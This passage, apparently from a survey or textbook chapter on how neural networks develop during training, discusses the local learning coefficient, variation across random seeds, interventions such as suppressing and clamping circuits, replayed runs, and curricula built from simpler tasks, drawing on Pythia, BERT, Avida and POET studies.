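Another approach computes a single number for the whole model at each checkpoint, the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). It measures how freely the weights can vary around their current values without raising the loss much. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe.

Consider all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

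V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the LLC. If there are two weights and the loss is x² + y², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the disc becomes 100 times smaller, but the strip only 10 times. A lower LLC therefore means that the loss constrains the weights less, and the theory treats such a model as simpler.

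Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, estimated the LLC by sampling. They took many small, noisy gradient steps from a checkpoint while a penalty kept the weights close to it. In the original form of the estimator,

estimated λ = (n / ln n) × (average loss at the sampled points − loss at the checkpoint),

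where n is the number of examples. If n is 100,000 and the average loss at the sampled points is 0.005 higher, the estimate is about 43. A high value means that small changes to the weights quickly make the model worse.

The formula assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, which a model partway through training usually hasn't reached. The estimate also depends on the sampling settings. Changes in the estimate during training are therefore more reliable than its exact values.

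#### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They used plateaus in the LLC curve as boundaries and found five stages.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 |

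The model improved in most stages while becoming more complex, but in the third stage it improved while becoming slightly simpler. The loss curve alone could not show this difference.

A second method, based on behaviour, supports some of these boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues recorded the model's outputs on fixed inputs throughout training, reduced them to a few main dimensions, and looked for distinctive bends in the resulting path. They found bends at about steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of the second and fourth stages, but none at the ends of the first and third.

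Hoogland and colleagues compared the stages with measures of behaviour and internal structure, and concluded that the stages were real. Barez and colleagues agree that the curves of the local learning coefficient (LLC) change when identifiable events occur, such as the formation of specialised attention heads. But the language-model result comes from a single random seed. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the analysis over five seeds only for much smaller transformers, which learned to fit linear relationships from examples in the input.

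#### Later versions and larger models

George Wang and co-authors later applied the LLC to individual attention heads in a two-layer model. As Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey recounts, the curves for different heads separated during training, and heads with the same function had similar curves. Heads with higher values tended to memorise more word sequences, while those with lower values tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. The method also led the researchers to a circuit for common word sequences that nobody had described before. One advantage over the usual tests for induction heads is that the researcher doesn't have to specify the type of head in advance.

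Barez and colleagues say that researchers can estimate the basic LLC at scale, but that the version for individual heads takes a lot of compute and has worked only on toy models so far. They describe the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective, because researchers have matched its changes to known transitions after training ended. Nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

Singular learning theory also doesn't directly describe ordinary training. In the theory, a *phase transition* is a sudden change in the weight settings that a Bayesian learner considers most probable as it receives more data, but a training run has only one setting of the weights at a time. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues acknowledged that the scientific status of phase transitions during a run was unclear. They conjectured that most of the sudden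 changes researchers report are transitions in the theory's sense, because the loss surface governs both. Later, reviewing the essay, Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the theory was promising but noted that it describes ideal Bayesian inference, which no computer can carry out at this scale. She considered its relation to gradient descent a key missing piece.

The essay also listed ways the programme could fail. Phase transitions might account for only a small fraction of a model's structure, or they might be so frequent that they would not help to organise it. Later results give some support to both worries. Ge and colleagues found many features that formed gradually, and work by Kangaslahti and colleagues suggests that a smooth stretch of training can contain many small breakthroughs.

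### Remnants of earlier training

Checkpoints can also reveal parts that would be misleading in a finished model. For example, Ge and colleagues found fading features in the random starting weights. The decoder norms of these features show that they existed before training began, but they respond to specific tokens, so someone who found one in a later checkpoint might assume that training had created it to process those tokens. Most features in the first two layers of Pythia 160M were of this kind. Some may still be useful, since training can make use of features it did not create.

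Class-selective neurons in image classifiers, such as those that respond to cats, are a different kind of remnant because training produces them. Research by Leavitt and Morcos and by Ranadive and co-authors led to the view that they are left over from early training.

Knowing when the neurons appeared could not have settled this, because a useful feature can also form early and last until the end. Preventing the neurons from forming, as in the experiment Saphra described, is a better test, but the result may depend on when the suppression starts. Suppressing them from the first step tests whether the network needs them to learn, while suppressing them from halfway through tests only whether the network still needs them for later training.

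## What repeated and altered training runs show

Researchers repeat a training run with different random seeds to test whether its history was typical. They also change runs on purpose (an *intervention on training*) to test whether an early stage influenced a later one.

*Path dependence* is the degree to which the final model depends on the particular course its training took. If every model trained in a certain way to add two-digit numbers ends up adding by columns, the details of any one run help little in explaining why. If half of them store their answers in a table instead, the shared data and network design can't explain why a given model has a table, so the explanation has to come from that model's own run.

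### Fifty runs of Pythia

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured how much the seed matters by training Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. With the original runs, this gives fifty runs of 154 checkpoints each. The seed changed the starting weights and the order of the documents, which also changed how the documents were packed into training sequences.

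The broad course of training hardly depended on the seed. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to improve around step 1,000 in all five model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, in the models' internal activity. The classifiers improved rapidly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, again with similar timing across seeds.

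Individual answers varied more. To compare two models' answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models answer four-option questions and each chooses every option equally often, they will agree on 25 per cent of the questions by chance, and a κ of .5 means that they agree on 62.5 per cent. On two sets of science questions, κ between seeds peaked at about .7 near step 1,000, fell to about .5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak may reflect the models' reliance on word frequencies at that stage, since these are nearly the same for every seed. By the end of training, two models with similar scores often disagreed on individual questions. An account of how one model came to answer a certain question may therefore apply only to that model, even though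 an account of when Pythia models learn to answer science questions can apply to nearly every seed.

Two of the fifty runs were outliers, with final accuracy on at least one task more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models, and they were the only runs in which the loss suddenly spiked. Since two of the ten runs of that size were outliers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of outliers is about 3 to 56 per cent. A researcher who had trained only one such model could easily have mistaken an unusual training history for a normal one.

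Differences between seeds can also come from the tests. Scores for gender bias varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small or badly written tests caused much of this variation.

### Capabilities that only some seeds acquire

The random seed can determine whether a model acquires a capability at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

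When results cluster like this, a gradual change in the odds of success can look like a sudden gain in ability. The average accuracy at a given size is

average = p × accuracy of successful runs + (1 − p) × accuracy of failed runs,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent and failed runs 5 per cent. As p rises from .3 to .7, the average climbs steadily from about 31 to 65 per cent, but the most common result jumps from 5 to 90. Someone who trained one network of each size would probably see the jump and might conclude that only the larger networks could learn the task.

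Zhao and colleagues found a minimum size. Networks with one layer never succeeded on longer numbers, however wide they were, although they added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, but most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them.

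In a second task, networks turned statements into questions. Changing "My unicorn does move" to "Does my unicorn move?" fits two rules, since the verb moved to the front is both the main auxiliary and the first auxiliary. The rules differ on "The dog that can bark will sleep". Moving the main auxiliary correctly gives "Will the dog that can bark sleep?", while moving the first gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" The question examples in training fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. When 90 per cent of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer networks applied it every time, but some always applied the wrong one. Three-layer networks mostly applied the correct rule about 70 per cent of the time, following neither rule consistently.

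Biderman and colleagues point out that a researcher who studies a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats seed-specific details as noise. That is reasonable when studying the timing of a gradual improvement, but here it would hide the result. An average of 70 per cent could come from networks that are each inconsistent or from a mixture of networks that score 100 and networks that score 0, and these cases need different explanations.

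Pretraining a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with a trained model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5 per cent, most runs scored near zero because they failed to produce a valid answer. With 10 per cent, some runs scored near zero and the rest scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With more than 20 per cent, all the runs reached roughly the level expected from guessing. Because most of the model's earlier training stayed in place, the experiment mainly shows variation in whether a damaged model relearns the answer format.

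To explain why networks of this kind learn to add long numbers, a researcher needs to know how often they succeed and how the successes differ from the failures. An early stage that both groups pass through may be necessary for success, but it can't explain why only some networks succeed. For example, some of Howe's arithmetic networks formed the right internal structure but never generalised.

### Different strategies from the same starting model

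Models trained with different seeds can also reach similar scores by different methods. The fine-tuned text classifiers that Saphra used as an example in The Gradient come from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). All the classifiers started from the same pretrained BERT, and the seed determined only the order of the data and the starting weights of a small output layer.

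One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A classifier that only checks for shared words would accept both. It can do well on ordinary test data, where shared words are often a good clue, so the researchers used a test set in which that clue fails.

They then examined the loss along a straight line between the weights of two trained classifiers, A and B:

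w(α) = αA + (1 − α)B, with α running from 0 to 1.

If A and B both have a loss of 0.4 and the loss halfway between them is 0.7, a barrier of 0.3 separates them. Juneja and colleagues found low barriers between classifiers that scored similarly on the special test and higher barriers between those that scored differently. The classifiers fell into two groups, each in its own region of low loss. One group mostly ignored word order, while the other used the grammatical structure of sentences but still relied on shortcuts.

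The seed helps explain why a given classifier ignores word order. Every classifier had the same pretraining, and the fine-tuning data explains why both strategies were available but not, on its own, why a given classifier adopted one of them. The seed's influence was probably strongest early in fine-tuning, since classifiers near the centre of a group did not leave it later. Juneja and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to predict a model's final strategy from its early connections to other models.

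### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied one feature of BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by combining repeated runs, interventions on training and tests of finished models.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds nests", one head may connect "builds" to its subject, "bird", and another may connect it to its object, "nests". Chen and colleagues call this *syntactic attention structure*. To measure it, they took each head's strongest link from each word, chose the best head for each type of grammatical relation, and calculated how often the links were correct.

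They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a test of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In each pair, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and either BLiMP grammar scores or loss across the 25 finished MultiBERTs, although one might expect models with more syntactic attention to score higher on BLiMP if it supports grammar. Earlier studies had found syntactic attention in finished models and shown that removing the specialised heads did more damage than removing others.

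Grammatical ability might still depend on syntactic attention. It might need only a certain amount, and all 25 models might have had enough. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* also suggests natural variation among seeds may have been too small to affect behaviour.

#### The order within a run

Chen and colleagues then trained BERT three times with different seeds and followed both measures. To date a sudden change without judging the curve by eye, they looked for the step t at which the slope of a measure f increased most:

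[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. In every run, syntactic attention rose abruptly at around step 20,000, just as the loss began to drop steeply. When syntactic attention levelled off, the grammar score began to climb. The changes were still abrupt on continuous versions of both measures.

This order alone doesn't show that grammar depends on syntactic attention, since both might depend on something else.

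#### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To test the dependence, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words.

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds. The loss in the table is the prediction loss alone.

| Training | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar score | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar score |
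|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the grammar score never showed its usual sudden rise. The penalty also raised the loss, but much of the damage seems specific to grammar rather than the result of a generally worse model. In the table, the suppressed model at step 300,000 had almost the same loss as the unaltered model at step 100,000, but its grammar score was 12 points lower.

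The timing also supports the idea that grammar depends on syntactic attention. When Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention, it appeared earlier, and grammar improved earlier too. Grammar began to improve before syntactic attention had stopped rising, which suggests that it requires only a certain amount. This would also help explain why the two are not correlated among finished models.

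The scores support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. At step 300,000, the suppressed models still scored 12 points above guessing, compared with 25 for the unaltered models. The researchers also note that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some grammatical abilities. Syntactic attention therefore seems to be needed for the usual rapid gain and for part of the final score, but some grammatical ability can develop without it.

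Promoting the structure throughout training left the grammar score about the same and made the loss much worse, probably because the added term forced the model to attend to grammatical neighbours even when other words would have been more useful.

#### Why brief suppression could help

When syntactic attention was suppressed, the loss began a separate steep fall at around step 6,000, well before the usual one. Chen and colleagues infer that the model was learning a competing strategy, which seems to use the meaning of words across a longer stretch of text. At about that time, the model's predictions from long contexts improved, and it paid less attention to the words nearest the one it had to predict.

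If the two strategies compete, early syntactic attention could slow the learning of other useful patterns. Briefly suppressing it would let the model learn those patterns first, and they might then help it learn syntactic attention. This would explain why, after 3,000 steps of suppression, syntactic attention appeared sooner than usual and rose more sharply. The loss was slightly but significantly lower than in unaltered runs at step 100,000, but this advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. The researchers picked 3,000 steps from several settings because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, so the early gain may partly reflect that choice.

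This result is consistent with the claim that the structure is needed, because the models with brief suppression still developed syntactic attention in full after the penalty ended. The penalty ended long before step 20,000, when syntactic attention normally appears, so the result shows only that the models didn't need whatever traces of it form in the first 3,000 steps.

When the penalty lasted longer, until after the alternative strategy had formed, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never occurred, even after the penalty was removed. Removing the penalty while the alternative strategy was still forming produced the worst models. A researcher who had tested only that timing would have greatly overestimated the harm that suppression does.

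The penalty on attention between grammatically related words may also have discouraged attention to nearby words in general, because related words are often close together. Chen and colleagues accept that something closely associated with syntactic attention might have caused the damage to grammar. One control would be to penalise attention between unrelated words that are equally close together. If grammar suffered just as much, the researchers would have to attribute the damage to the loss of nearby context.

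### Clamping parts of a circuit

Researchers can use a penalty to make a structure less likely to form. They can also supply a working part from the first training step and see how quickly the rest develops. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) call this *clamping*. They fixed selected activations at the values a perfect circuit would produce and trained the remaining parts as usual.

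Their network was a two-layer transformer. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another example of one of the two characters. The network had to give the matching label. The labels changed from one input to the next, so the network could not memorise them and had to find the right one in the input, as an induction head does. At first it learned to pick one of the two labels shown, which gave 50 per cent accuracy. After a plateau, its accuracy rose suddenly to almost 100 per cent.

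A simplified calculation shows why clamping can identify the parts behind such a plateau. Suppose that a circuit works only as well as the product of three quantities, a, b and c, and that the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent increases *a* at a rate proportional to (1 − *abc*)*bc*. If *a*, *b* and *c* all start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If a researcher clamps *b* and *c* at 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as fast, and the error in *a* shrinks smoothly from the start. A part that still shows a plateau when everything else is clamped probably contains several interacting pieces.

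Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of the real circuit in turn. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern hardly changed the shape of the loss curve. Supplying the whole output of the first layer shortened the sudden drop from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000. When they clamped everything needed to find the right character, the network learned to copy its label with no plateau. From these and similar runs, they identified three interacting parts: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the final character to the earlier one, and copying the label to the output. In most earlier accounts, researchers had focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy.

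Singh and colleagues used clamped runs, which separate the parts of the circuit, to explain two delays that looked alike in ordinary training. The circuit took longer to form when there were more kinds of character, and also when there were more possible labels. In the clamped runs, extra characters slowed matching but not copying, while extra labels slowed copying but not matching.

#### Clamping and progress measures

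A progress measure can closely resemble a clamp. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, a researcher can replace the matching part with a perfect one and measure how well the network copies. When Singh and colleagues did this, copying still seemed to improve suddenly. But in the ordinary run, copying had developed alongside an imperfect matching part, which gave it little useful input at first. Clamping supplies the perfect part throughout training, so it shows how copying develops when matching doesn't limit it.

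A clamped run differs from the ordinary run it is supposed to explain. It shows how quickly copying can form when matching is perfect, and the difference between the two runs is evidence that matching causes delay. But it doesn't show the sequence of small improvements by which the parts developed together in the ordinary run.

Results can also depend on how the clamp is done. Singh and colleagues first tried copying the first layer's trained weights from a finished network. The second layer learned much faster if the finished network had started from the same seed. Networks with different seeds store the same information along different directions, so a second layer with other starting weights has to learn which directions to read. Fixing the activations instead avoided this problem. But clamping every first-layer head to attend to the previous token slowed training severely, possibly because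 some of those heads normally help with copying.

The researchers also trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Each head could learn the task alone, but took longer than the full network. The additional heads therefore sped up training but were not necessary for the final ability. Removing any head except the strongest from the finished network had almost no effect, so that experiment alone would have missed how the other heads helped during training.

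### Replaying a run from the middle

A researcher can also return to a checkpoint and let training continue differently. Biologists have done the equivalent with bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve nearly identical populations of *E. coli* in a solution containing glucose and citrate. This species normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but one population evolved the ability after about 31,500 generations. Either this took a very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations had made the ability easier to evolve.

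Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples throughout the experiment. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008) describes how Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived them and let them evolve again. None of about 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor gained the ability to use citrate, and neither did any of 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples gained it significantly more often. The researchers concluded that by generation 20,000 the population could not yet use citrate but had acquired some change that made the ability more likely to evolve.

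The same design would suit a capability that only some training runs acquire. A researcher could restart a successful run from several checkpoints, using many data orders for each. Suppose 6 of 20 branches from step 1,000 learn to add long numbers, compared with 19 of 20 from step 3,000. Something that formed between those steps probably made success more likely, even if no test score changed. All the branches would need the same amount of further training and the same learning rates, or the later ones might succeed only because they had trained longer. The researcher would then have to find out what had changed, for example by clamping or resetting one part at a time.

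Branching experiments have shown how soon in training an image classifier settles into one region of low loss. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Jonathan Frankle and co-authors partly trained a network, copied it, and finished training the copies on differently ordered data. Copies made early in training ended up with a loss barrier between them, but later copies did not. The barrier disappeared when they copied ResNet-20, a small image classifier, about 3 per cent of the way through training, and when they copied the larger ResNet-50, trained on more varied images, about 20 per cent of the way through.

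Juneja and colleagues show that a shared training history doesn't always determine which region a model reaches. Their classifiers started from a fully pretrained model and still ended up in separate regions. This doesn't contradict the image results, because fine-tuning introduced a new task and a new output layer with random weights. Earlier training may fix a model's region for the original task but leave several regions reachable for the new one.

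Chen and colleagues also removed the penalty at different times in different runs. These runs are closer to the bacterial experiment because they concern a particular structure, syntactic attention. They show when a model loses the potential to develop that structure, whereas the bacterial replays showed when a population gained the potential to use citrate. The comparison is imperfect because the penalty had already altered the model's training before each branch.

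### Which run a training example explains

The difference between one run and a procedure also matters in *data attribution*, the search for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. For the actual run r, a researcher estimates the effect of leaving out one example z:

effect in this run = f(r) − f(r without z),

where f measures the behaviour. For the procedure, the researcher averages this difference over many runs with other data orders.

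Suppose an example raises the probability of a certain answer by 10 percentage points if it falls in the last tenth of training, and by 1 point if it comes earlier. If it came near the end of the actual run, its effect there was 10 points. Averaged over random orders, its effect is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 points.

A developer deciding whether to keep the example for the next model needs its average effect across training runs, because nobody yet knows where in training it will fall. Someone asking why an existing model gives that answer needs the example's effect in the run that produced the model. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers commonly confuse the two questions. They cite methods from 2022 and 2023 that treat attribution as a question about retraining, and a 2025 method by Ilyas and Engstrom that holds the run fixed.

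Neither quantity shows how the example had its effect. The example might have taught the model the answer directly, or it might have strengthened a feature that later training used. A researcher would still need checkpoints from before and after the model saw the example to tell these apart.

### What large models rule out

Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, the fifty runs studied by van der Wal and colleagues together used a little more than half as much compute as one run of the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters. They trained no models larger than 410 million parameters because their computing resources were limited. In 2024 Lovish Madaan and co-authors trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, which by the same estimate took about four times as much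 compute as that one large Pythia run. Madaan's checkpoints were not public when van der Wal and colleagues published theirs.

Interventions multiply the number of training runs, because each altered run needs an unaltered one for comparison, preferably with several seeds of both. Testing ten release times for a penalty with three seeds each would take 30 runs, not counting controls for side effects. Researchers can save compute by using small models, but these may not behave like large ones. Branching from a checkpoint 90 per cent of the way through training takes only a tenth of the compute of a full run, but it can't test a stage that was complete by then.

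Singh and colleagues hope that clamping will be computationally feasible in larger models. They estimate that a clamped training step takes about three times as much computation as a progress measure, but a clamped circuit may form in far fewer steps. Their evidence comes from networks that each took about seven minutes to train on a 2018 laptop.

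## Training on chosen simpler tasks

To test whether learners master a hard task by first learning easier ones, a researcher can train some learners with the easier tasks and some without, then compare how many in each group learn the hard one. Richard Lenski ran one of the clearest experiments of this kind on evolving computer programs rather than neural networks.

### A logic function built from simpler ones

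In the Avida software, each "digital organism" is a short program that copies itself, with occasional errors. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started every population with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs. Programs that ran faster made more copies, and the researchers sped up any program that computed one or more of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest function, EQU, gives a 1 wherever two strings match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. Computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations.

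Each function multiplied a program's speed by a fixed factor, from 2 for the two easiest functions to 32 for EQU. The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row pools results from 36 reward schemes, with ten populations each. Eight schemes left out one simpler function and 28 left out a pair. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, so no single function or pair was essential. In the 23 successful populations in the first row, the program just before EQU could compute between four and eight of the simpler functions, but each function was missing from at least one of these programs. Different populations can therefore reach EQU by different routes, as with the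 shells of the *Cerion* snails.

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more genomes on average than those in the first row, 21.5 million against 12.2 million. Both totals are a tiny fraction of the roughly 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions. With no reward for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the parts, much as a network trained on a single parity gets no credit for finding only some of its variables. Still, no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent, and longer runs might have done better.

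#### Harmful steps

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population, mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at step 111 of the line that led to the final winning program. Of these steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent and may have survived only because useful mutations soon followed in the same programs.

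Step 110 was much more harmful, destroying the program's ability to compute the NAND function and cutting its fitness by more than half, but the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed step 110 in the new program, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on that step.

Losing NAND halved the program's reward, but the line recovered with the next mutation. That mutation added the EQU function, which multiplied the reward by 32, and destroyed the AND function, which divided it by 4. The reward therefore rose fourfold over the two steps. Only two programs ever had the damaged genome, and one of them happened to undergo the mutation that produced EQU.

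A harmful mutation came immediately before the one that produced EQU in five of the 23 successful populations, and EQU depended on that harmful mutation in three of those five. In 20 of the 23, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function. Testing only the first program able to compute EQU would therefore miss some functions that its ancestors had been rewarded for.

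A population of programs can survive a harmful mutation in one of them because the others are unchanged. Gradient descent changes a single model, so there are no others to continue from if an update is harmful.

### Obstacle courses for a walking robot

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), Rui Wang and co-authors describe a program that invents tasks while it trains neural networks to solve them. Each network controls a simulated two-legged robot on a course that may contain gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The robot gains points by moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved if the robot reaches the end with at least 230 points.

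POET starts with flat ground and one untrained network. Once a network scores at least 200 on its course, POET can create new courses by randomly changing that one. It keeps a new course only if that network scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy. It gives priority to unusual courses. POET trains a separate network for each active course and regularly tests whether a network from one course does better on another course than that course's own network.

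Wang and co-authors trained new networks directly on courses that POET had solved, to see whether the other courses were necessary. They used the same training method, which tries 512 random variations of the weights at each step and moves the weights towards those that score well. The best scores in five runs were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps. The robots had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

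A second comparison trained networks on a series of simpler courses leading toward a target course. Networks started on flat ground, and each new course either kept each obstacle the same or changed it by one increment toward its form in the target course. These networks often solved the target courses in the easiest of three groups, but they failed to reach the targets in the two harder groups.

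The comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and co-authors chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved, although POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand. They also gave each comparison run only as many training steps as POET had spent on the chain of courses leading to that target, including transfers. That budget excludes the steps POET spent on branches that contributed nothing, which nobody could have identified in advance. The results show that a direct series of easier courses can fail where a branching search succeeds, but not how often the branching search would reach a target chosen beforehand.

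#### Stepping stones unlike the goal

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who later co-wrote the POET paper, argued in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often don't resemble it. One of their examples comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among variations. A picture of a car descended from one that looked like an alien's face. Someone who wanted a car and kept only the pictures that looked most like one would have discarded the face.

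In one example from POET, the stepping stone was harder than the goal. A network on flat ground had learned to move forward while kneeling. At iteration 400, POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it often stumbled. It eventually learned to stand up and jump, and at iteration 1,175 POET copied it back to the flat course. After further training there, it scored 349. The kneeling network, trained for 3,000 iterations on flat ground without the transfer, reached 309.

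A person listing the components of walking on flat ground would probably not include jumping over stumps. The stumps helped because they made kneeling a bad strategy, so the network gave up kneeling, which had worked well enough on flat ground to keep it from finding a better gait. A list of component tasks based on the final task can therefore omit what made learning possible. But unfamiliar tasks don't always help, and POET had to try many transfers to find the ones that worked.

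### Whether one skill saves data for another

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) tests whether learning one skill reduces the data a language model needs to learn another. If a model needs 1,000 worked examples to learn sums with a carry, but only 600 after it has learned sums without one, then sums without a carry would count as a prerequisite. A model might still learn a skill without its prerequisite, but it would need more data.

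The Skill-it method uses these relations to adjust the mix of data during training, favouring skills that still have a high loss and skills that help the model learn them. The table shows a language model's loss on four kinds of task after further training (lower is better).

| Task | Random order | Easy to hard | Hard to easy | Skill-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers | 2.297 | 2.368 | 2.391 | 2.158 |
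| Describing code in words | 0.246 | 0.203 | 1.099 | 0.223 |
| Understanding questions | 1.965 | 2.199 | 2.060 | 1.895 |
| Detecting toxic language | 3.106 | 3.496 | 3.058 | 3.129 |

Ordering examples from easy to hard helped with describing code but did worse than random order on the other three tasks. Skill-it beat random order on three of the four. This mixed result is a reason to doubt that easier examples should generally come first.

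Needing less data for the harder task also doesn't show what the network reused from the simpler one. Practice on sums without a carry might teach a network to add columns, or only to put a three-digit answer after the equals sign. Both would reduce the number of carry examples it needs, but only column addition would help explain how the network carries.

Sometimes a model learns a task only if its training includes simpler examples. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) uses a task in which a model looks up a number in one table, looks up the result in the next table, and so on. If the first table sends 3 to 5 and the second sends 5 to 2, the two-step answer for 3 is 2. A transformer trained only on four-step problems could not learn them, but one trained on an even mixture of one-, two- and four-step problems did learn them. All three kinds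 were present throughout training, so the easier problems did not have to come first.

### The same examples in a different arrangement

Adding simpler tasks usually changes both the examples a model receives and their order. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) kept the examples the same and changed only how they were grouped.

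The hard task was to compute b^(a^x) modulo 59, where the model had to infer the hidden numbers a and b from examples. For example, with a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the inner power a^x is 8, and 6^8 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 59. The two simpler tasks were to compute a^x and b^x, also modulo 59.

Lee and colleagues trained one group of transformers on sequences of ten examples of a^x and ten of b^x, followed by four of the combined task. They trained a control group on the same kinds of example, with the same weight on each task in the loss, but with only one task in each sequence. The test used pairs of a and b that had not occurred together in training.

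Both sets of models became accurate, so grouping was not necessary for learning the hard task. But the models trained on grouped sequences made fewer errors. They could also often answer the first combined problem in a sequence, because they had inferred a and b from the simpler problems. A control model could only guess at that point, because its sequence had not yet provided information about a or b.

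The two groups also seem to have computed the answer differently. Lee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the inner power and the value of b from the models' internal activity. During the combined task, the classifiers worked well on the grouped models, mostly in the middle layers, and much less well on the controls. When the researchers changed a and b between the simple examples and the combined ones, models trained with four or eight combined examples per sequence failed and didn't improve as they saw more combined examples. This shows that these models relied on the simple examples. Lee and colleagues describe their evidence about the internal mechanism as correlational, since they didn't alter the internal activity.

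The intermediate value differs slightly from the answer to the simpler task. With a = 2 and x = 6, the inner power is 64, and the simpler task's answer is 5, the remainder after dividing by 59. Powers of b repeat every 58 steps, so the combined task needs the remainder after dividing by 58, which is 6. The model can therefore reuse what it learned about a, but it can't use the simpler task's answer directly.

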